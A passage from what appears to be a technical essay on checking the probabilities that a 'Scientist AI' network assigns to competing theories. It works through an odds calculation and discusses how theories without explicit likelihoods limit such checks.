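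2⁻¹⁰ × e¹⁰ ≈ 21.5

If the network gives the two theories equal probabilities, it is wrong by a factor of 21.5, which anyone can confirm without a test distribution or resolved cases. The same calculation works for both rare and common theories. *AI and World Models* (2026) similarly notes that proofs are easier to verify than to create, and that reliable non-AI software can check them. It also notes that the short-term plans for Scientist AI use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine.

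The calculation gives only relative probabilities. If A and B are the only candidates, B's probability is 96%. If there is also an undiscovered theory with twice the posterior weight of B, B's probability is 33%, but the odds of B over A are still 21.5 to 1. Importance weights have the same limitation when a network misses part of the posterior.

A larger problem is that most theories in ordinary language have no explicit likelihood. "Stress causes heart disease" doesn't imply how many cases to expect in a particular study. Someone has to add assumptions about the size of the effect, the other causes and how the researchers chose their subjects, and different assumptions can reverse the ranking of two theories. A developer could require the system to include these assumptions in each theory. That would make more scores checkable, but the theories would be longer, and many likelihoods would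 still require a sum over hidden causes that nobody can compute exactly. If a theory comes with a program that simulates data, scientists can train a likelihood estimator for it and test that estimator on simulated data.
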